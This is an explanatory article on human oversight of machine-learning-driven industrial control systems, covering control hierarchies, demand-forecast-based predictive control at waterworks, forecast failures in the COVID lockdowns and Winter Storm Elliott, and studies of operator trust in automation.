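# Human oversight of industrial control systems driven by machine learning

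## What does it mean for machine learning to drive an industrial control system?

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, computers, valves and motors that keeps a physical process at the values its owners want. Waterworks, power stations, refineries and factories use these systems. An operator in the control room supervises the process and can intervene, but automatic controllers make nearly all of the routine adjustments. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for those adjustments by hand. With machine learning, software fits a model to recorded data, and the model replaces part of the handwritten rules.

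A learned model drives a control system when its output changes what the equipment does. A model that forecasts tomorrow's water demand drives the system if its forecast is used to set the pumping schedule, even if a person has to approve the schedule first. Software that predicts when a bearing will wear out and notifies the maintenance crew does not drive the system.

### One pump, from the valve to the business plan

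A chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops (Skogestad, 2017, *Economic Plantwide Control*), and no single program handles them all. *Plant-Wide Control Approach*, a trade-press article from Control Global, describes how engineers divide the problem by place, giving each process unit its own local control, and by time, into layers that work at different speeds. Control becomes more centralised in the higher layers.

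A single pump can illustrate these layers. Suppose a pump at a waterworks lifts treated water into a reservoir above a town, and the flow should now be 300 cubic metres an hour. That target is called a setpoint. The bottom layer consists of a flow meter in the pipe and a valve that throttles the flow, neither of which makes control decisions. The meter can take a reading in milliseconds, while the valve needs seconds or longer to move.

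A local feedback controller, usually a PID controller, sits above them. A PID controller subtracts the measured flow from the setpoint to get an error, then positions the valve using a weighted sum of three terms. The proportional term uses the present error to make an immediate correction, the integral term uses the error accumulated over time to remove any gap that persists, and the derivative term uses the speed at which the error is changing to damp the movement so that the flow does not overshoot. The controller repeats this calculation at least once a second. If the setpoint is 300 and the meter reads 290, the controller opens the valve a little, without checking whether 300 is the right setpoint.

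That number comes from the supervisory layer, which revises it over minutes based on the reservoir level, the pressure in the mains and the state of the other pumps. Many plants use model predictive control for this layer. The controller plans over a forecast horizon (how far ahead it predicts), carries out the first step, then plans again. Site optimisation is slower, working on a timescale of about an hour for one part of a plant and a day for the whole. At the waterworks, it decides which pumps run when, so that the reservoir fills at night if electricity is cheaper then. In plants without software for this, experienced operators do it by hand.

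The top level is business planning. *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*, a section of a process-control textbook, describes a company that sets its long-term plans from projections of market demand, the availability of raw materials and past operating costs. The company plans weekly, monthly or quarterly, often with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under linear limits. This planning might decide the month when the pump comes out of service for an overhaul.

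The arrangement works only if the control layers run at sufficiently different speeds. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) calls for a clear separation of time scales, so that fast and slow controllers do not interfere with each other, and ties the pace of its coordinating controller to the slowest subsystem below. Suppose the pump's flow takes half a minute to settle at a new setpoint. A supervisory layer that issued another setpoint every ten seconds would be correcting the flow before it had finished responding to the last one, and the flow could begin to swing. A learned model is under the same constraint, so even if it could compute a hundred setpoints a second, the plant could not use them.

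Engineers also sort plant equipment by the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Its levels match the layers described above only roughly, because they classify devices and networks, while the layers classify decisions by speed. The flow meter and valve sit at level 0, the PID controller at level 1, the operator's screens and supervisory software at level 2, and site-wide systems at level 3. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. Predictive machine learning typically appears at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5. Some modern local controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect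 anomalies or help to balance loads. At levels 2 and 3, models check for early signs of faulty equipment, predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators. In most of these examples, the model informs a person. None of them is a model that writes the setpoints for a whole process, although researchers in process control treat that as a natural next step.

### Where learning enters

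Learning can enter at three places, and the choice matters a good deal to whoever has to check the result.

A demand forecast predicts how much customers will draw from the process. For the waterworks, it estimates the cubic metres of water they will use in each hour of the next day, based on past consumption, the weather and the calendar. The forecast affects the equipment only through the site optimisation or the predictive controller, which converts it into setpoints using a calculation that engineers wrote and can inspect.

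A learned model predicts how the plant will respond to a given setting, such as how high a reservoir will stand and what the pressure will be at the edge of town if the pump runs at 300 cubic metres an hour until midnight. Engineers can also derive a model from physics, but pipes corrode and pumps wear, so a model fitted to recent data may match the real plant more closely. An optimiser then tries candidate settings on the model and picks the best one that stays within the limits.

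A learned policy is a trained model that maps the state of the process directly to control actions or setpoints, without that search. For example, it can take reservoir level, pressure, time of day and electricity price as inputs and output a flow setpoint. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how machine learning can provide setpoints in place of the optimiser that works over hours or days, or a feedback law in place of the model predictive controller beneath it.

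An operator can check a forecast of 6,000 cubic metres against the day's metered total, and a predicted reservoir level against the real one. When a policy returns only a setpoint, the operator has no prediction to check and can judge the setpoint only by experience or by the plant's later behaviour, which also depends on everything else that happened that day.

Engineers keep all of this apart from the safety instrumented system, separate equipment that shuts a process down when it reaches a dangerous limit, whatever the main controller does. For the pump, this could be a pressure sensor with its own logic and circuit breaker, which cuts the power if the pipe is close to bursting. Without this separation, one fault could both cause the danger and disable the protection. If the controller and the shutdown logic shared a sensor, and the sensor stuck at a low reading, the controller would drive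 the pump harder while the shutdown logic did nothing. Separate equipment also keeps the logic small enough for engineers to test case by case, which they cannot do with a large trained model. CISA lists a class of safety instrumented systems among the kinds of automation that involve no machine learning.

A shutdown system covers only a narrow set of events, though. It would never trip because a policy let the reservoir run low every evening or wasted a fifth of the electricity. A person or another piece of equipment has to catch decisions that are bad but not dangerous.

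### What a person has time to check

Human review is any check by a person on a machine's decision, and it takes three forms. In approval before action, a person must accept the machine's proposal before it takes effect. In supervision with veto, a person watches the machine act and can stop or change what it does. In an audit after the fact, a person reviews records of decisions that have already taken effect.

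The phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur these arrangements. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of manufacturing research, reports a definition in which the system recommends and the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute, so approval comes before action. Many people would also use the phrase for someone who watches a screen with a stop button in reach, which is a much weaker arrangement.

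The speed of a controller rules out some forms of human oversight. A person can approve each decision only if there is time to read the proposal before the next one arrives, and if the proposal is still valid once they have read it. A local controller that recalculates once a second makes 28,800 decisions in an eight-hour shift, so nobody can approve them. A supervisory controller that revises the setpoint every five minutes makes 96, and an operator could just about approve those for one pump. With fifty pumps, the operator would have to approve 4,800, or ten a minute.

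An operator can veto a bad action only if they have time to notice it, decide what to do and intervene before the process does harm. A large reservoir may take hours to drain, so an operator who notices a poor setpoint twenty minutes late can still correct it. A pressure surge after a valve slams shut travels through the pipe in seconds, which is too fast for the operator to prevent harm, even with a stop button.

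| Layer | What it settles for the pump | Typical interval | Approval before action | Supervision with veto | Audit after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and valve | Measures and throttles the flow | Milliseconds for a reading, seconds or longer for a valve movement | No | No | Yes, from logs |
| Local feedback controller | Valve position | A second or less, up to several seconds | No | Only by switching the whole loop to manual | Yes, from logs |
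| Supervisory system | Flow setpoint | Minutes | For a few important changes | Yes, if the process is slow enough | Yes |
| Site optimisation | Hours in which the pump runs | An hour to a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business planning | Volumes, overhauls | Weeks to months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People still have some control over the fast layers, because engineers approve a controller's tuning before they switch it on. They approve the rule the controller follows, but not its individual decisions. Approving the rule is a good substitute for reviewing each decision of a PID controller, which has three numbers to tune and behaves in ways engineers know well. It is a poorer substitute for a learned policy with many thousands of parameters, because nobody can tell from the parameters what the policy will do in an unusual state.

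Human review is easiest near the top of the control hierarchy, where mistakes also spread furthest. A wrong daily schedule leads to wrong setpoints at every level below it, and a PID controller holds whatever setpoint it is given, so it won't correct the error.

### Levels of automation

Human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, has an older vocabulary for how much a machine does by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest, a person does the whole task, and at the highest, the computer does all of it and may not report back. The middle levels are the relevant ones for a control room. At level five, the computer carries out its choice if a person approves. At level six, it announces the action in time for a person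 to stop it, and at level seven, it acts and then reports what it did. These levels correspond closely to approval, veto and audit, although supervision with veto also covers stopping an action already under way.

A single scale is awkward for a plant that automates some jobs fully and others hardly at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, accordingly split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level:

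- Gathering information: flow meters report every few seconds, and software discards impossible readings.
- Analysing it: a model turns past consumption and the weather into a forecast of tomorrow's demand.
- Deciding: an optimiser, or the operator, chooses the hours in which the pump will run.
- Acting: the controller opens the valve until the flow matches the setpoint.

A traditional waterworks automates almost all of the action but leaves much of the decision-making to an operator, who enters setpoints. Adding a machine-learned forecast formally automates only some of the analysis. But an operator who routinely enters the schedule the forecast implies is no longer making much of the decision, even though no one has reconfigured the system. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it.

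The levels are useful for description, but Jamieson and Skraaning consider them less useful for prediction. They wrote that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human factors models had shown little utility in predicting performance, though the paper they cited for this was still in preparation. If they are right, a plant cannot tell from the level it picks how well its operators will catch errors.

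How well they do depends partly on trust, which is easy to confuse with reliance. Trust is the belief that the machine will do well, and reliance is letting it act. An operator with forty alarms on the screen may rely on a forecast she doesn't trust because she has no time to work out another. Her colleague may trust it completely and still check it because the shift procedure requires it. Pereira and colleagues describe overtrust as blind acceptance of an AI system's decisions and undertrust as systematic rejection of them, but accepting and rejecting are actions, so both descriptions are of reliance. Control-room logs also show only reliance, since they record which setpoints the operator let through and not what the operator believed.

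Machine learning models can forecast demand, so a water plant can act before its customers open their taps. After a long run of good forecasts, operators have a reason to check them less closely. How can the plant change its output before demand changes, and how much should people still review once they trust the model?

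## How does a demand forecast change output in advance, and how does it fail?

A plant forecasts demand because it cannot change its output as fast as its customers change their consumption. A water treatment works has to alter its flow gradually to avoid disturbing its filters, and a cold power station may need hours to start. A plant that waits for demand to rise therefore responds late and has to cover the shortfall from stock, if it has any.

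Many waterworks wait for the reservoir level to change before they adjust production. Under this level-based control, the production setpoint depends only on the reservoir level and rises as the level falls. In *Higher energy efficiency and better water quality by using model predictive flow control*, Bakker, Verberk and colleagues compared this method with predictive control at five Dutch waterworks. They put the lag between demand and production under level-based control at two to four hours. Production at the treatment plant has nearly the same peaks and troughs as the town's demand, and the reservoir does little to smooth them. The method is simple and robust, though, and forecast errors cannot affect it.

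Predictive control adds two steps before the setpoint is set. A forecasting model estimates demand for each hour of the forecast horizon, typically 48 hours at the Dutch works. An optimiser then searches for the cheapest production schedule that meets this demand within the plant's limits. The first value in the schedule becomes the local controller's setpoint. The optimiser takes the forecast as given, just as the local controller takes its setpoint, so neither corrects a wrong forecast.

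### The planning problem

Engineers write the optimiser's task as a formula. A simple version for one tank is:

minimise Σ [ c(t) P(t) + λ (P(t) − P(t−1))² ]

subject to S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is the output in hour t, and c(t) is the cost of producing one cubic metre in that hour, mostly for electricity. S(t) is the stock in the tank at the start of the hour, and D(t) is the forecast demand. In the second line, the new stock equals the old stock plus what the plant adds, minus what customers draw. Engineers also set limits on the stock, the output and the change in output from one hour to the next.

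The squared term penalises sudden changes, and λ weights this penalty against the cost of electricity. One jump of 30 m³/h adds a penalty of 900λ, while three steps of 10 m³/h add only 300λ in total, so a high λ favours gradual schedules.

After the first hour, the predictive controller reads the actual stock, gets a new forecast and solves the problem again. Replanning corrects small errors automatically. If customers drew 105 m³ instead of 100, the tank holds 5 m³ less than planned, and the next plan starts from there. Replanning can't correct an error discovered too late for the plant to change its output.

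The formula also assigns no value to water left in the tank at the end of the horizon. With flat electricity prices and a small λ, the cheapest schedule therefore draws the stock down to its lower limit by the last hour. Engineers usually prevent this with a minimum final stock or a longer horizon.

### A tank with a peak on the way

Suppose a small tank contains 100 m³ and must stay between 40 and 200 m³. Output starts at 100 m³/h, can reach 150 m³/h and can change by at most 30 m³/h from one hour to the next. Forecast demand for the next four hours is 100, 100, 180 and 180 m³, because a factory in the supply area plans to start a large batch in hour 3.

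The table compares three ways to run the plant. The first simply copies the last hour's demand. Plans A and B use the forecast.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand (m³) | 100 | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Copying: output (m³/h) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Copying: stock at end of hour (m³) | 100 | 100 | 20 | 30 short |
| Plan A: output (m³/h) | 130 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
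| Plan A: stock at end of hour (m³) | 130 | 180 | 150 | 120 |
| Plan B: output (m³/h) | 100 | 130 | 150 | 150 |
| Plan B: stock at end of hour (m³) | 100 | 130 | 100 | 70 |

Copying fails because the plant responds to the peak an hour late and can then add only 30 m³/h. Both plans get through the peak because they raise output before it arrives. If the engineers require 120 m³ at the end of the four hours, the optimiser must return plan A. No other schedule reaches that level, because plan A raises output as fast as the limits allow and then holds it at the maximum.

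Now suppose the factory cancels its batch and demand stays at 100 m³/h. Under plan A, the tank starts hour 3 with 180 m³ and a setpoint of 150 m³/h. Demand in the first two hours matched the forecast, so replanning has changed nothing. The tank gains 50 m³ an hour and passes its limit after 24 minutes. It would overflow, with the level reaching 230 m³ by the end of the hour.

An operator can prevent this only by cutting output to 120 m³/h, the largest cut the limits allow, at the start of hour 3. The tank then ends the hour at exactly 200. To make that cut, she has to know about the cancelled batch before the hour begins, perhaps because the factory rang the control room. Watching the screen more closely wouldn't help, since every demand reading up to then agrees with the forecast.

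Plan B waits an hour before raising output. If the peak doesn't come, the tank holds 180 m³ at the end of hour 3. By then the controller has a reading that contradicts the forecast, and it cuts output to 120. The tank ends hour 4 at its limit of 200 m³, and a further cut to 90 lowers the level. Unlike Plan A, Plan B doesn't need a person who knows something the model does not and acts on it in time.

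Plan B doesn't score better than plan A under the formula. Each plan changes output once by 30 and once by 20, so the smoothing penalty is 1,300λ for both. At a flat electricity price, the only difference is that plan A pumps 50 m³ more and leaves 50 m³ more in the tank. The formula leaves out the risk of an overflow because it uses a single forecast as if it were certain. Engineers have to account for that risk themselves, for example by accepting a lower final stock or by planning for several possible demands at once.

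Plan B is less safe than plan A if the peak is higher than expected. If it reaches 200 m³ an hour instead of 180, plan B ends with 30 m³ in the tank, below the lower limit, while plan A still has 80. Which plan is better depends on how likely each error is and how serious its consequences would be.

### Planning above the average

Most forecasting models output a number close to the average of the possible demands. That is the right number to plan for only if a shortage and a surplus of the same size do equal harm, which is rarely the case. Running out of water, for example, harms a town more than storing too much.

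Suppose each cubic metre of shortage costs 4 and each cubic metre of surplus costs 1. Adding one more cubic metre to the plan saves 4 if demand turns out higher than planned and wastes 1 if it turns out lower. Adding water therefore lowers the expected cost as long as four times the chance of a shortage exceeds the chance of a surplus. The two sides balance when the chance of a surplus is 4/(4+1), or 80%. The plant should plan for the 80th percentile, which is the level, or quantile, that demand stays below in 80% of cases.

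Suppose the forecast for the peak hour is 180 m³, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 m³. The 80th percentile is then about 197 m³. Planning for 180 m³ gives an expected cost of about 40 an hour, and planning for 197 m³ gives about 28. The plant therefore cuts its expected cost by about 30% using the same forecast.

A tank complicates this because errors carry over from one hour to the next. In plan B, the stock after both peak hours depends on their combined demand, which is forecast to be 360 m³. If the errors in the two hours are independent, the 80th percentile of the total is about 384 m³ and the tank ends at 46 m³, just above its lower limit. If one cause, such as a hot afternoon, drives both errors, the 80th percentile is about 394 m³ and the tank ends at 36 m³, which is too low. Weather tends to cause shared errors like these, so a planner who adds a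 margin hour by hour can misjudge the total.

Averages are least useful when demand depends on a single event. If there is a 10% chance that the factory cancels its batch, demand in hour 3 will be either 180 m³ or 100 m³, but the average is 172 m³. A plan for 172 is a little low if the batch goes ahead and far too high if it doesn't. It is better to give the optimiser both scenarios and require a schedule that respects the limits in either.

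### What predictive control gained at real waterworks

Bakker and colleagues ran their experiments in the first half of 2011, when all Dutch water supply systems were unmanned and about half used predictive control. They chose five systems that had predictive software installed on top of the older level-based control, which remained as a fallback. Each system ran for one week under each method.

At one site, production flow changed ten times as often during the week of level-based control as during the week of predictive control. Steadier flow should also make the water cleaner, because a sudden change can push particles through a sand filter. The team therefore measured turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, as well as energy. The figures below show how predictive control differed from level-based control.

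| Waterworks | Energy per m³ | Energy costs | Turbidity | Difference in demand between the two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flevoland | −1.0% | −1.7% | −12% | About 1% |
| Roosteren/Susteren | −5.3% | −7.4% | −18% | About 1% |
| De Beitel | −3.0% | −4.2% | −28% | 7% |
| Eindhoven | −1.4% | −3.2% | 0% | 14% |
| Hoogveld | −2.5% | −7.0% | No figure | About 1% |

Costs fell further than energy use at every site, because the c(t) term led the optimiser to move pumping into cheaper hours. At Hoogveld, the share of energy used at the high weekday tariff fell from 57.3% to 48.2%.

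The percentages understate the effect in one way, because they include pumps that feed customers directly. These pumps respond to pressure, so flow control has no influence on them. At Flevoland, only about a quarter of the energy use depended on flow control. Counting only the energy use that depended on flow control, the cost savings at the five sites ranged from 4.3% to 9.2%.

The true gains may also be smaller. Each method was tested for only one week, and warm weather in late April raised demand during the level-based weeks at De Beitel and Eindhoven. Pumps use more energy per cubic metre when they push more water through the same pipes, so the higher demand would make level-based control look worse than it was. The lead author also worked for DHV, the company that supplied the software. In *Better water quality and higher energy efficiency*, the journal version of the study, Bakker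 and Vreeburg (2013) put the fall in turbidity at 12–28%, which omits the 0% result at Eindhoven. A saving of a few per cent in energy costs seems well supported, since all five sites showed a saving, but the effect on water quality is less certain.

A longer comparison in Poland showed larger savings. Bakker and Rajewicz (2014), in *Advanced control of a water supply system*, compared three weeks of each method at a plant that supplies part of Poznań. Production flow varied 83% less under advanced control, and energy costs were 11.5% lower. But the new system also lowered pump pressure by 29%, which by itself saves energy and reduces leakage, so the forecast doesn't account for the whole 11.5%. In a more recent simulation, *Model-Based Control of Water Treatment with Pumped Water Storage* (2024), a predictive controller reduced pressure fluctuations and greenhouse gas emissions compared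 with a reactive one. The Dutch and Polish measurements are stronger evidence, because a simulation's results depend on the equations used to model the plant.

None of these studies isolates the value of machine learning. They compare control that uses both a forecast and a planner with control that uses no forecast, and the Dutch software worked mainly from past measurements of outflow. A more sophisticated forecast might add little at such sites. Bakker (2014), in *Optimised control and pipe burst detection by water demand forecasting*, concluded that weather data improves water forecasts only slightly in a moderate climate. He also found that larger supply areas have smaller percentage errors but larger absolute ones. Whether a tank overflows depends on the absolute error, so a large waterworks may need a large margin even when its percentage error is small.

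### When the past stops being a guide

The Dutch trials ran in ordinary weeks. A forecast is most likely to fail under distribution shift, when live data differ from the data the model was trained on.

The kind of forecast matters less here than one might expect. In a statistical model, people choose the form of the equation and software fits its coefficients to past data. In a learned model, such as a neural network, the software also works out most of the form. Human forecasters use judgement, often to adjust a model's figure. The line between statistical and learned models is blurry, and both depend on the past resembling the future.

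The lockdowns of 2020 made that assumption false within days. EDF, France's main electricity provider, forecasts mostly with a generalised additive model, a statistical model that adds up a separate smooth curve for each input. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) reported in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* that such models usually have an average error of around 1% there. In the first weeks of the lockdown, the error was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

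The model's inputs explain why. The version the three EDF researchers tested used the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and the load one day and one week earlier. On a Tuesday in late March, the calendar input was still "Tuesday", although the country was using electricity as it would on a Saturday. Only the earlier loads could reflect the change.

Learned models had the same problem. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) tested a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a support vector machine on day-ahead forecasts. In most cases, none of them captured the new pattern.

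Grid operators' own forecasts, which also rest on historical data, shifted toward overestimating demand during the pandemic. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compared April 2019 with April 2020. California's grid operator overestimated demand by 1.28% in 2019 and by 5.39% in 2020. Germany's forecast went from an underestimate of 3.51% to an overestimate of 2.49%. Because the German error was smaller in 2020, anyone who tracked only its size would have missed that it had changed direction.

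One remedy is to let the model adapt to new data. Obst and colleagues kept the curves of the French model fixed and multiplied each by a factor. After each new reading, a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy data, changed the factors in proportion to the latest forecast error. Making the filter react more strongly speeds up adaptation but also makes the forecast follow random noise in normal weeks. The researchers therefore allowed one large adjustment when the lockdown began. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to anticipate the change in France. Accuracy returned close to its level before the pandemic, although the tests used recorded temperatures and a real forecast would have had to use predicted ones.

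A model can also adapt to a temporary change as if it were lasting. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested a statistical model that forecasts up to a year ahead. It estimates the general level of demand by exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent data more weight, and then holds that level constant for the whole forecast. When a forecast started in spring 2020, the model projected the low lockdown demand forward, and its forecast stayed too low for much of the following year. Adding the lockdown dates as an input returned the forecast level to its normal range, with a temporary drop of 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, but nobody had the full list of dates in spring 2020.

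Demand data alone can't show whether a sudden fall will last three weeks or three years. The successful corrections to the forecasts all used outside information, such as the date of a government order or another country's experience. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox* corrected its forecasts with mobility data, which record how much people move around. Similarly, the operator under plan A could help only because the factory had phoned her.

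### Winter Storm Elliott

Most forecasts were too high during the lockdowns, which is less harmful than forecasting too low. They were too low in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to the eastern United States. Grid operators there cut off more than 5,400 MW of customer demand at various points to keep the system stable, the largest controlled cut in the history of the eastern grid.

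*Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined the demand forecasts of eight grid operators. The report is by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards. Each operator had forecast peak demand for 23 and 24 December four times, from four days ahead to one day ahead. Only eight of these 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 9.88%, while many of these operators normally aim for about 3% or less.

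Models fitted to past demand produced the forecasts, which some operators then adjusted by hand. Most of the models used three years of history, and many had no comparable day in their data, because cold snaps were rare, especially on holiday weekends. Most operators expected the holiday to lower demand, as it usually does, but the cold raised it by more.

Demand also rises steeply in severe cold, and the models had little data from such temperatures. Homes with heat pumps then need electric resistance heating, and FERC and NERC noted that these homes' hourly demand at −10°F (−23°C) can be up to four times as high as at freezing point. Some operators later reran their models with corrected temperatures and still got demand wrong, so bad weather forecasts were only part of the problem.

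PJM, which runs the grid for more than 65 million people, had demand below its forecast early on 23 December, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). A controller that replanned from those early readings would, if anything, have lowered output. Demand then climbed from about 88,000 MW before dawn to about 131,000 MW in the early evening. The day's peak was 136,010 MW, compared with a projection of around 127,000 MW just before the day began. PJM's first forecast, made days earlier, was 14% too low, according to E&E News's *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*.

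PJM's pumped storage plants serve the same purpose as the tank. They use spare electricity at night to pump water uphill and release it through turbines when demand peaks. On the night of 23 December there was no spare electricity, because many generators had failed and demand at its lowest point was about 40,000 MW higher than at any other overnight low in a decade. PJM could not refill the reservoirs, so it entered the next morning's peak with very few hours of stored power.

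Generator failures did more damage than the forecast errors. PJM had about 158,000 MW of operating capacity going into 23 December, nominally enough to cover the higher demand. By the following morning, about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable. PJM avoided cutting off customers, but it had to curtail exports to neighbours that were already cutting off theirs. An accurate demand forecast would have given operators earlier notice, but it could not have brought frozen power stations back into service.

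None of this was apparent beforehand from average accuracy. Between 1 and 23 December, PJM missed its 3% target for the daily peak on only one day.

Silverstein, an expert quoted by S&P Global, called average error a "wholly inappropriate" measure of such forecasts because the misses matter, not the average.

Two of the eight operators, LG&E/KU and Santee Cooper, had added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error, and they had the lowest errors of the group for 24 December. Adding a margin is a rough way of planning for a high quantile, so this result fits the 4-to-1 example. But two operators on one day are weak evidence, and a margin will always look good on a day when everyone else's forecasts are too low. FERC and NERC recommended that operators prepare for a wider range of outcomes several days ahead. Judging whether people's corrections improve forecasts in general requires evidence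 from more than one storm.

### Errors that the plant's own data can hide

Control room operators can at least tell when there is a lockdown or a storm. Other failures start inside the plant or its supply chain, and the data may look normal throughout.

Sensor faults are the simplest case. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 100 m³ while demand is 180 m³/h and output is 150 m³/h. The real stock falls by 30 m³ an hour, reaches its lower limit after two hours and runs out after three hours and twenty minutes. Replanning doesn't help, because every new plan starts from the same false reading. A slow drift is harder to spot. If a flow meter reads 5% low, a model trained on its readings will forecast 5% too little, and comparing the forecast with the same meter will show no error. At a demand of 100 m³/h, the shortfall is 120 m³ a day, more than the tank held at the start. Only an independent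 measurement, such as the tank level, can reveal the fault.

In a supply chain, each company's forecast can distort the next one's. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week, forecasts that next week's sales will equal this week's, and keeps two weeks of forecast sales in stock. When sales rise to 110, the shop orders 110 to replace what it sold and 20 more to raise its stock, 130 in all. Its wholesaler follows the same rule, so it orders 130 plus 60, or 190, from the factory. The next week, sales stay at 110 and the shop orders 110. The wholesaler now has too much stock and orders only 70. Customers changed their purchases once, by 10%, while orders to the factory went from 100 to 190 to 70. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. A learned model at the factory could forecast these swings quite accurately, and the factory would then ramp its output up and down even though customer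 demand had barely changed. The usual remedy is for the shop to share its sales figures with the factory.

An optimiser can also turn small errors in a model into large ones. Suppose ten schedules would each really cost €100, and a model predicts the cost of each with a random error whose standard deviation is €5. The optimiser picks the schedule with the lowest predicted cost, which will be about €92 on average, but the plant pays €100. The gap grows as the optimiser searches more schedules. With a thousand, the lowest prediction falls to about €84 on average, and the plant still pays €100.

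The error does more harm when it is systematic. If a model's training data include no pump flows above 140 m³/h, its predictions for those flows are guesses. If it wrongly predicts that the pumps become more efficient above that rate, the optimiser will select those flows every time. Engineers can use a safety envelope, the set of states and actions they have fixed as permissible, to keep the search close to conditions that the data cover.

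Perhaps the most deceptive failure begins when a plant can't meet demand, because its records then show what it delivered rather than what customers wanted. Suppose peak demand is 160 on half of all days and 200 on the other half, and the plant produces exactly what its model forecasts, with no stock to draw on. The model first forecasts 180, the correct average. On busy days the plant delivers only 180, so the records show 160 or 180, with an average of 170. After retraining, the model forecasts 170. The records then show 160 or 170, and the next forecast is 165. The forecasts sink towards 160, and the shortfall on busy days grows from 20 towards 40.

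FERC and NERC avoided this error in their analysis of Elliott. Where operators had reduced demand during the peak, the report compared the forecasts with an estimate of what demand would have been otherwise. A plant that retrains its model automatically needs a similar correction, and its operators may not notice if it is missing. In the example, the average gap between forecast and recorded demand shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5 as the shortages grow, so an operator who judged the model by that gap would think it was improving.

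## What does growing trust do to an operator's checking?

An operator who sees a model's recorded errors shrink will probably trust it more, and may then check it less. Researchers have studied the link between trust and checking since the 1980s, mostly by putting students in charge of simulated plants. In *Trust and Human Intervention in Automated Systems*, Moray, Hiskes and colleagues noted that many people claimed a human and a computer together did better than either alone, but that there was little quantitative modelling of what makes the human step in.

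### Trust on a simulated pasteurisation plant

Pasteurisation makes a good laboratory task. Milk or juice has to get hot enough to kill bacteria without spoiling. It stays too cool if it flows through the heater too fast and burns if it flows too slowly.

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on a plant of this kind. Participants supervised the process and could run a pump automatically or by hand. In some conditions, the researchers made the automatic pump inaccurate, so that the flow differed from the setpoint. They compared participants' trust ratings with how much the participants used the automation and how closely they monitored it.

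Participants' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even an error that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

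Watching a trusted machine less is a sensible way to divide attention, as long as trust matches the machine's actual reliability. Participants in this experiment could match their trust to the pump's reliability because they could see its errors. An operator can't see such errors in a forecasting model that learns from its own shortages.

In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) followed trust over many runs of a similar plant. Trust fell when they introduced a fault that made a pump miss its setpoint, then recovered gradually over later runs. Their statistical model therefore predicted trust from its previous level as well as from faults and the plant's recent performance.

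Trust alone did not explain who switched to manual control. For *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), Lee and Moray also asked participants how confident they were of running the plant by hand. In general, participants used the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when self-confidence was higher. Habit and personal preference mattered too. A simplified version of their model is:

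A(t) = φ A(t−1) + α [T(t) − C(t)] + b

A(t) is the share of run t that the participant spends in automatic control. T is trust, C is self-confidence, and b reflects the participant's general liking for automation. The factor φ sets how much of the previous run's habit carries over, and α weights the gap between trust and self-confidence.

Suppose an operator rates her trust at 8 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 5. With φ at 0.7, α at 5 percentage points and b at 9, the formula gives a steady 80% use of the automatic controller. A fault then cuts her trust to 4, below her self-confidence, and her use of the controller falls to 60%, 46% and 36% over the next three runs. Habit makes her reliance change more slowly than her trust.

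Reliance can also rise without more trust if the operator's self-confidence falls. An operator who hasn't scheduled the pumps herself for a year may accept a schedule she has doubts about because she would trust her own even less.

The same relationship seems to hold between people. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two simulated process-control experiments. In the first, participants' allocation of tasks depended on trust in the same way for both, but less strongly with a human partner.

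Other findings from the pasteurisation plant are less secure. Muir and Moray concluded that trust is based first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and finally on its predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their earlier replication did not find this sequence. Its undergraduate participants ran a simulated pasteuriser with various errors, and dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. They also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original participants. Even the starting level of reliance may therefore depend on who takes part and when.

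### What automation leaves for the operator

The pasteurisation experiments measured when people take over from automatic control. In *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked whether they would still be able to, reasoning mainly from earlier studies of operators.

Designers automate a plant because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to. The operator gets the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little support for doing them. She typically has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, call a more experienced colleague or take over herself.

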